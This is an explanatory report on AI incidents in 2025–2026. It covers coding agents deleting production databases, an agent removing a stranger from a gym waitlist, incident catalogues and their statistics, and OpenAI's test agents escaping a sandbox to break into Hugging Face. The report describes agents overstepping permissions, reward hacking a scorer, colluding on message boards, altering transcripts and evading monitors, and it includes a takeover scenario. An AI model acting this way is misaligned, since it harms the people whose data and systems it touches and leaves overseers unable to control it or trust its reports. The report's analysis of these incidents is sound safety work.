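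|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings showed less improvement than the automated scores. They counted roughly half as many bad answers from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o in conversations about suicide, and more than half as many in the other two groups. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were hard, so the error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

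The comparison is a year old and covers only one company's models, so it can't show how chatbots behave in late 2026. Cheng's wider comparison also used older models, and even the least flattering one endorsed users' behaviour far more often than people did.

If the families are right, separate conversations with the same product led to separate deaths. Each would be a contained failure, because the harm did not spread beyond the people close to the user. But the conversations may share a cause, as the school-bus violations did, in which case the deaths would add up without forming a single incident, making them easy to miss. They are also less visible than a car crash on a public street, because a harmful conversation may be discovered only if a family searches a dead relative's account.

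A quick rollback also depends on the company running every copy of the model. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng's team tested are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. If the developer of such a model found the same fault, it could publish a corrected version but could not withdraw the copies people already had.

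## AI agents that deleted data or overstepped their instructions

An AI agent can do damage directly, because its tools let it change files, send commands and make bookings, whereas a chatbot's flattery does harm only through what the user then does. Since 2025, coding agents have deleted several companies' databases, and the people affected have described some of these cases in detail.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

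PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, told the story on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He gave this order of events:

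1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes away from the live system, which they call production.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details.
3. To fix the mismatch, it set out to delete a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for an API token, which works like a password when one program sends commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
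5. It sent Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.

Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. He had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage.

The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could reach was three months old, and PocketOS resumed running on it. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

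Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said this took 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer.

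PocketOS's full data came back about two days after the deletion, and its customers could work for part of that time, with large gaps in their records. Many reports describe a 30-hour outage, but that is how much time had passed when Crane wrote his post. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists "significant data loss", although Railway says PocketOS has all its data again.

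The table separates what Railway confirmed from what only Crane reported.

| Claim | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the production volume with a token it had found | Yes | Confirmed |
| The token gave more access than its purpose required | Yes | Confirmed |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Yes | Not addressed |
| The agent broke explicit rules in its instructions | Yes | Not addressed |
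| The recent backups were gone | Yes, at first | No, they only looked unavailable |
| The data came back | Yes, on Sunday | Confirmed |

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it covered the data's recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Crane and Railway disagree about whether users could limit what a token could do. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do so. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, including some restricted to a single project, but the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and the easiest path produced one with too much access.

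The deletion was over in nine seconds, before anyone could have stepped in, so a faster way to stop the agent would not have helped PocketOS. The size of its loss depended almost entirely on how much data Railway could restore.

PocketOS could not have counted on recovering its data. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days earlier, and asked on the company's support forum whether any copy survived. An employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether the disaster backups could have saved that customer's data too. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and the chief executive's attention, which most customers can't expect. Railway has since changed its API so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already did.

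### Other deletions and a gym waiting list

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent made by the software company Replit destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. In *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, Danilchenko counts the Replit and PocketOS deletions among four such wipes in ten months. He argues that each happened because a safeguard was missing, and that a more capable model would not have made up for it. The Replit case also first came to light on X, and the attention forced the company to update its agent, according to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026).

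In September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reportedly deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, adds that commenters on Reddit thought the user was to blame. At more than 450 files a second, a user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost thousands.

An AI agent harmed someone its user didn't know in an Australian case that the news media picked up in August 2026. The user, Andrew, who works in the AI industry, had asked the agent to book gym classes. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents, with a model from Anthropic. The agent found a flaw that let it book much further ahead than the gym allowed.

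Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him to the top. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Genie in the Wild* that the agent told Andrew it had removed the person in first place to test what it could do. The booking system never checked whether users were cancelling their own reservations, so the removal went through and Andrew moved up to third. Alarmed, he asked the agent to undo the change, but it said it could not add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

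Andrew is the only known source for most of this. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software responded to a request for comment. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) nevertheless calls it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

The story closely resembles Dragan's imagined restaurant booking, except that Andrew's agent told him what it had done and he objected. The harm was tiny because the waiting list was for a gym class. The agent's method would have been no safer on a waiting list for surgery, where the harm could have been serious.

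### Misread instructions and knowing overreach

Some of these cases look like incompetence and others like misalignment. The best evidence for telling them apart is the record of what the agent did before the damage. If an agent noted a restriction and then broke it, it is unlikely to have misunderstood. *Scheming in the wild* collects several examples that users posted on X, and the table compares them with PocketOS.

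| Agent | What it did | Sign that it had registered a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Antigravity | Told to clear a cache, it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs | None |
| Cursor at PocketOS | Deleted a volume, unasked, with a token from an unrelated file | General rules in its instructions, which it cited only afterwards |
| An OpenClaw agent with access to email | Deleted or archived hundreds of emails | The user told it several times to stop |
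| OpenAI's Codex | Gave itself permission to write a file while in read-only mode | It had noted the read-only restriction in its reasoning |
| Claude, in a coding tool | Wrote a message authorising a website's launch, launched it, and claimed the user had sent the message | The false message itself |

Antigravity's deletion looks like plain incompetence. The email agent's case is harder to judge because the agent may not have processed the commands to stop during the deletion. The last two cases are the clearest examples of overreach, if the posts are genuine.

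The PocketOS case falls in between. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, and Crane calls this a confession. But a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. The rule the agent quoted was also about destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not clearly cover deleting a storage volume.

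The sequence of actions is more reliable. If the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, destroying the live data was a mistake. But whatever it believed, it overstepped when it fetched a token that nobody had given it for the task and used it to delete something without being asked. If its guess had been right, it would still have overstepped, but probably nobody outside PocketOS would have heard about it.

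The trouble began when the agent met an ordinary error, a situation that researchers have also set up in experiments.

### METR's catalogue of deliberate overreach

METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, lists only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* held 44 of them. METR scores each case on two scales:

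- **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope.
- **Deception** is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight someone would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard a human would have found it to do the same, and deception by how hard the behaviour would be to discover reliably.

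Of the 44 cases, 25 involve elements of both overreach and deception, though they don't necessarily score high on both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. The gym case would count as overreach with little or no deception, because the agent immediately reported what it had done.

METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. It concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, if someone had applied it. It also judged that the agents were far from able to set up a rogue copy of themselves that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

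The finding about monitoring is encouraging, but it partly reflects how the cases were collected. The catalogue includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it would miss an agent that successfully erased its traces. METR warns that companies may have failed to report, or to catch, much more severe incidents. Monitoring can also catch a failure too late to prevent the harm. Hourly log checks would easily have found the PocketOS command, but only after it had deleted the volume.

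The catalogue is also not a sample of ordinary use. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR judged more than 100 solutions in those tests to be cheating and picked the most interesting ones. Companies shared two cases anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's share is large at least partly because it published detailed accounts, so the catalogue can't be used to compare how often different companies' agents overstep. The count was also made before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

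### How the Loss of Control Observatory counts

A much larger collection comes from the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Observatory searches X for posts in which users show what an AI system did, usually in a screenshot. *Scheming in the wild* describes the method and the results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

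| Stage | Method | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Collect posts that mention AI, contain a word for scheming or a strong reaction, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly irrelevant | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its images and scores it from 0 to 9; posts with at least 5 stay in | 895 posts |
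| Merging | Software groups posts about the same event, and the researchers check the most widely shared ones | 698 cases |

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but the 698 cases are "scheming-related", a broader category. A case can qualify if the system only acted against its user's intentions or only concealed something. Some press reports call all of these cases losses of control, which makes most of them sound worse than they were.

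In all, 516 cases, or 74 per cent, scored 5. This score means that the post gives clear evidence and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. Another 152 cases scored 6 and 29 scored 7. None scored 9, which the researchers reserve for unambiguous evidence of something serious.

The only score of 8 went to an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which were not written to provoke such a post.

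To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand and compared their results with those of nine language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint scores was 0.77. But the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how often the model errs on the many irrelevant posts. If it wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 1,000 of the posts that should have failed, about 180 of the 895 would be false.

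Most of the harm in the collection was slight or easy to repair, since the agents worked mainly with code and data that had backups. The exceptions include these:

- Claude Code deleted a company's entire production infrastructure, which held two and a half years of students' work.
- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund received a request for a small sum and sent about $270,000 in tokens. The token's price fell by 60 per cent.
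- Kiro, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, deleted and rebuilt an environment, which led to a 13-hour outage.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that poor understanding could explain these cases at least as well as scheming. They found no catastrophic cases, and all the cases described here fall far below the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues set for loss of control.

### Why more reports need not mean worse agents

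The Observatory's most quoted result is a rise in cases from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, or 4.9 times as many. To see what could lie behind it, it helps to break the count down:

reported cases = number of uses × chance of failure per use × chance that a failure becomes a case in the database

Only the second factor describes how the agents behave. The Observatory measures only the product of the three factors. Its main gap is that it doesn't count the uses in which an agent could have failed but did not, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The figures below are invented, except for those in the last row.

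| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 29 million |
| Failures per session | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| Share that reach the database | 6.5% | 11% |
| Reported cases | 65 | 319 |

Here the agents are as reliable at the end as at the start. With 58 million sessions in the last month, they could have become twice as reliable and still produced 319 cases.

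Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out publicity as the explanation. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7 times, and negative posts about AI in general grew 1.3 times, so the rise was not simply people complaining more about AI. But these comparisons don't account for how many people were using agents rather than chatbots, and agents spread quickly in those months. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models for agents. Someone who moved from a chatbot to an agent that winter could lose files to it for the first time. The researchers list four possible causes without choosing between them: wider use, more capable models, a greater tendency to misbehave and changes in reporting.

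The later figures less clearly show a steady rise. The Observatory recorded 306 cases in July 2026, 94 per cent more than in June, according to *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The OECD's monitor covered this under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. July's total works out to 9.9 cases a day, compared with 10 a day in the 32 days up to 12 March. If the Observatory still counts cases the same way, the rate in July was about the same as in that earlier period, and June, with roughly 158 cases, was a dip.

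By August the total had reached 1,664. Accounts differ on when that total starts. Eastern Eye (2026) attributes more than 1,600 cases to 2026 alone, while the other report gives a running total. Either way, the monthly average was well under 319 cases.

Reports from one platform also leave out most of the world's users. Most of the people who posted cases in 2026 were software developers. A nurse or a clerk whose agent misfiles a record may not recognise the failure, and an employee who does may not be free to publish a screenshot. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore think their count is almost certainly too low. They are probably right, but knowing that cases are missing doesn't help anyone judge the trend, because the number missing is unknown and may change from month to month.

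Other databases give quite different impressions. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 entries for all kinds of AI between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Observatory found about three times as many in June and July alone. The OECD says that incidents in its own monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't show whether incidents have become rarer relative to use, because the amount of news about AI is no guide to how much people use it.

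Wider use can increase the total harm even if agents become more reliable, as the earlier formula showed, but more reporting only adds cases to a database. The remedy also depends on the cause. If newer models overstep more often, developers need to change how they train them. Wider use requires tighter permissions and better backups, even when the models are improving.

### Measuring the failure rate itself

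The companies that run the models hold most of the missing data. To distinguish a rising failure rate from rising use, they would have to publish how many actions each model's agents took each month and how many of those went against the user's intentions. They could estimate the second number by checking a random sample of sessions against the same criteria each month. Unlike a count of incidents reported on X, this estimate wouldn't depend on which users choose to post.

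Reports of how often agents overstep their instructions should give a rate per action as well as per session, because agents now work for longer at a time. If an agent oversteps on average once in 10,000 actions, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of overstepping at least once in a session of 50 actions and a 4.9 per cent chance in a session of 500, though it is equally reliable per action in both. The figures should also distinguish agents that can only read data from those that can delete it. Otherwise, a change in what users permit could look like a change in the model.

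Running old and new models on the same tasks with the same permissions would compare them more directly, although test tasks may not resemble real work. A survey of randomly chosen developers could estimate how many incidents go unreported by asking how often an agent had deleted something against their wishes and whether they had told anyone.

Cloud companies could also contribute data. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions its customers reverse. If it can tell which commands came from agents, it could also compare agents' deletions with people's. The count would miss any unwanted deletion that nobody noticed within the 48 hours.

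## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from reaching the outside world, and the agents got out. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that they had.

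Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still did not know who the attacker was. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside account based on the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

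### A test with impossible tasks

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to break in. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

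Some of the tasks seem to have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task can only score by cheating, and a persistent agent keeps looking for a way to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

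Training had already rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI later found that when the expected tools were missing or broken, its models had increasingly searched their surroundings for another way to finish, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received the reward. The reward depended only on the result, as the diner's satisfaction does in Dragan's restaurant example.

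### How separate agents became a group

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they began to leave messages for one another there. The first message, left on 12 May during a training run, read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI erased this message board in early July when it rebuilt the service, but agents in the next round of tests soon made new ones.

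On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some handed out assignments. Others, with little of their computing budget left, ran experiments that could ruin their own scores but might help the rest.

An invented example shows how sharing changes the risk. Suppose 700 isolated agents each have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a way into a company's systems. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent, but on average only three or four get in. If the agents share what they find, one success is enough to let in all 700.

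Something close to this happened on 11 July. One agent obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Waymo's cars each made the same mistake separately when they passed school buses. The misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents also had a common cause, but the agents built on one another's work, so the group got further than its members could have alone.

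### What the agents were after

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gives much the same explanation, but Wijk and colleagues came to a different one.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not use this method because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Platformer, a technology newsletter that had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal answers, told its readers it had been wrong.

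The evidence for this is good but imperfect. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents and the solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and many agents clearly had both aims.

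On either account the agents were trying to get a higher score, so this was reward hacking. But learning to fool the scorer lets an agent cheat on every task, instead of only the one whose answer it stole.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI was not checking transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. They would then have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have mistaken the results for exceptional hacking skill.

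Many agents recognized that the attack was not allowed. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." By the standard applied earlier to coding agents, noting a restriction and then breaking it points to misalignment rather than a misunderstanding. Refusals were very rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part, and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

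### What they reached and what they damaged

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They got from the first worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also used another person's account at a company OpenAI does not name, and a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal.

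The damage was modest by comparison. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and confirmed that its published software was clean. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never went into the live product. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face could replace the stolen keys and rebuild the affected machines, but a leak is harder to undo. One agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone could have downloaded them before Hugging Face noticed.

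The break-in counts as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, because nothing in the published accounts suggests losses anywhere near their threshold for loss of control. It comes closer to California's definition of a catastrophic risk, at least in the agents' conduct. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control, two kinds of conduct the law lists, but they did not cause harm on the scale it requires.

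### Who noticed, and how long it took to stop

The table gives the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another in training and reached the internet | A team inside OpenAI saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could go on |
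| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | |
| 11 July | Got data from Hugging Face at 04:38 and ran commands there by 16:07 | |
| 12 July | Mostly stopped running at about 01:30, for unknown reasons | |
| 13 July | | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
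| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts. It cut off the agents' access a little over two days after they first obtained its data, a period that included a weekend. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

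Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, where no outside provider could block the analysis.

OpenAI took much longer. Its staff began to stop the tests almost 12 days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, but only five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. The company could halt its agents fairly quickly once it saw a reason to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it had missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. OpenAI says that the significance of this was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible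 for handling incidents.

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some keys found among its agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. The software developer Simon Willison calls this his favourite detail of the affair (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

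### What OpenAI then paused

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. It reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut it down.

In August OpenAI announced a wider pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it had suspended reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

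Despite the new controls, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

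### What was luck and what was design

The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop all of them without anyone else's help. Hugging Face's monitoring and key cancellation also worked as intended. These protections would probably help in a similar case.

Other limits on the harm were due more to chance. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, and by early that morning all 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The investigators think some outside process stopped them, but they don't know which. The attack had mostly died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

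OpenAI also learned of its part in the attack partly by accident. The alert on 19 July came from a separate test, in which agents running on a different model found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. The failure was more persistent than it had looked on 13 July, because the keys and code still worked after the first agents had stopped. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have learned of its involvement for some time.

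The agents' narrow aim also limited the harm. Their access would have let them destroy data or demand a ransom, but they were looking for information about a test and had no reason to do either.

Less conspicuous agents would have been much harder to catch. These agents crashed a service that OpenAI's staff relied on, and Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions. They also described their plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI says that the reasoning monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible for agents this open, but it is little evidence that the monitoring would catch agents that leave their plans out of what they write.

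Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed an interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent succeeded in making a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The cases they found were small, obvious trials, and whenever an agent gave a reason, it was trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. But people investigating an incident read the same transcripts, so if the agents had set out to deceive human reviewers from the start, they would have needed few new techniques.

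Several constraints limited what the investigation could establish. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text. By comparison, the NTSB, a public authority, did not need Uber's approval to publish its reconstruction of the Uber crash.

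### Halfway to a takeover, or a badly secured test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in a separate essay that week. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her starting point for the comparison was a single agent that edits a test so that its code passes, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked together for days on general ways to defeat a scorer and hide the evidence.

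Cotra expects another jump of that size to lead agents to try to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and she thinks they will likely be able to do so within about six months. She imagines that the agents could then draw newer models into the group and disable the systems that might expose them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more and more of its work to AI, until the agents controlled how it built its next models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models. Her six-month estimate covers only the first step, the hidden presence.

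Others were less impressed by the break-in. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says that "little about the OpenAI–Hugging Face hack was new" and examines why it caught people's attention. Willison (2026) shared a commentary by Martin Alderson whose title raises the possibility that it was "a very bad marketing stunt". Alderson also points out that Hugging Face has to run strangers' code and models as part of its business, which gives attackers many more openings than they would have at most companies. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's monitoring and management.

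OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" and attributes it to impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. In its later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was evaluating its own products. They also don't cover research and testing, where developers run their newest models first and often without such safeguards.

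The sceptics are right about the damage, and right that better security would have prevented it. A sandbox with no route to the internet would have kept the agents in, whatever they were trying to do. But poor security doesn't explain why nearly every agent that came across the plan joined it, including many that had noted it was outside their task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

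METR's June catalogue had already listed dozens of agents that knowingly overstepped, but OpenAI describes July's events as the first known case of a group of agents attacking someone without authorisation.

Cotra's "50%" is harder to assess because it describes a distance without a unit, not a probability, and the second half may contain the hardest steps. The July agents pursued a goal that ended with the test, and Cotra concedes that they were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky". To take over a company, agents would need a goal that outlasts their task and the ability to keep running while their owners tried to shut them down. In June, METR had judged agents to be far from having that ability, and in July OpenAI began to stop its agents within hours of recognising what was happening.

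Her argument about speed is more persuasive. Agents went from cheating alone to cheating in organised groups in about half a year, though two data points are weak evidence of a trend. The case is good evidence that current agents will cooperate in serious wrongdoing to get a better score, and that a leading developer can overlook it for weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the agents want anything beyond the score.

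80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also says that the attack caused no major damage, but that a target with weaker security might have fared far worse. This is compatible with Alderson's point, because Hugging Face may have been both unusually easy to enter and unusually quick to notice the attack. Neither the attack's success nor the small loss is therefore a reliable guide to what would happen at a hospital or a water company.

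### Similar incidents at other laboratories

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. The tests were misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The case weakens the idea that the July break-in was unique to OpenAI. It also partly supports the sceptics, because the immediate cause was again a test environment that failed to contain the models.

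The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent), and no resulting harm. The number is small, and hacking tests are more likely to elicit this behaviour than office work is. But unlike the counts of incidents on X, it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards during incidents.

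### The official response

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued practices on what they call "control incidents".

OpenAI's own plan illustrates the decisions involved in such practices. The company is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to leave a test environment, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attacks on other organisations' security. It is also deciding who may stop a run. Under its new procedure for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so a rule like this would have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in if it had covered that alert. It is less certain whether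 the rule would also have led OpenAI to examine the model's training.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's findings. Outside researchers could investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited them. Wijk and colleagues admit that, while writing, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

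## Experiments in which small faults led to worse behaviour

Before the July break-in, OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for getting past an obstacle in the wrong way. Even if such a fault affects only a few training tasks, how much it matters depends on whether the model learns a trick for those tasks or becomes worse behaved in general. In the second case, one badly designed test could affect everything the model does for every user, and few people would think to look for the cause in a coding exercise.

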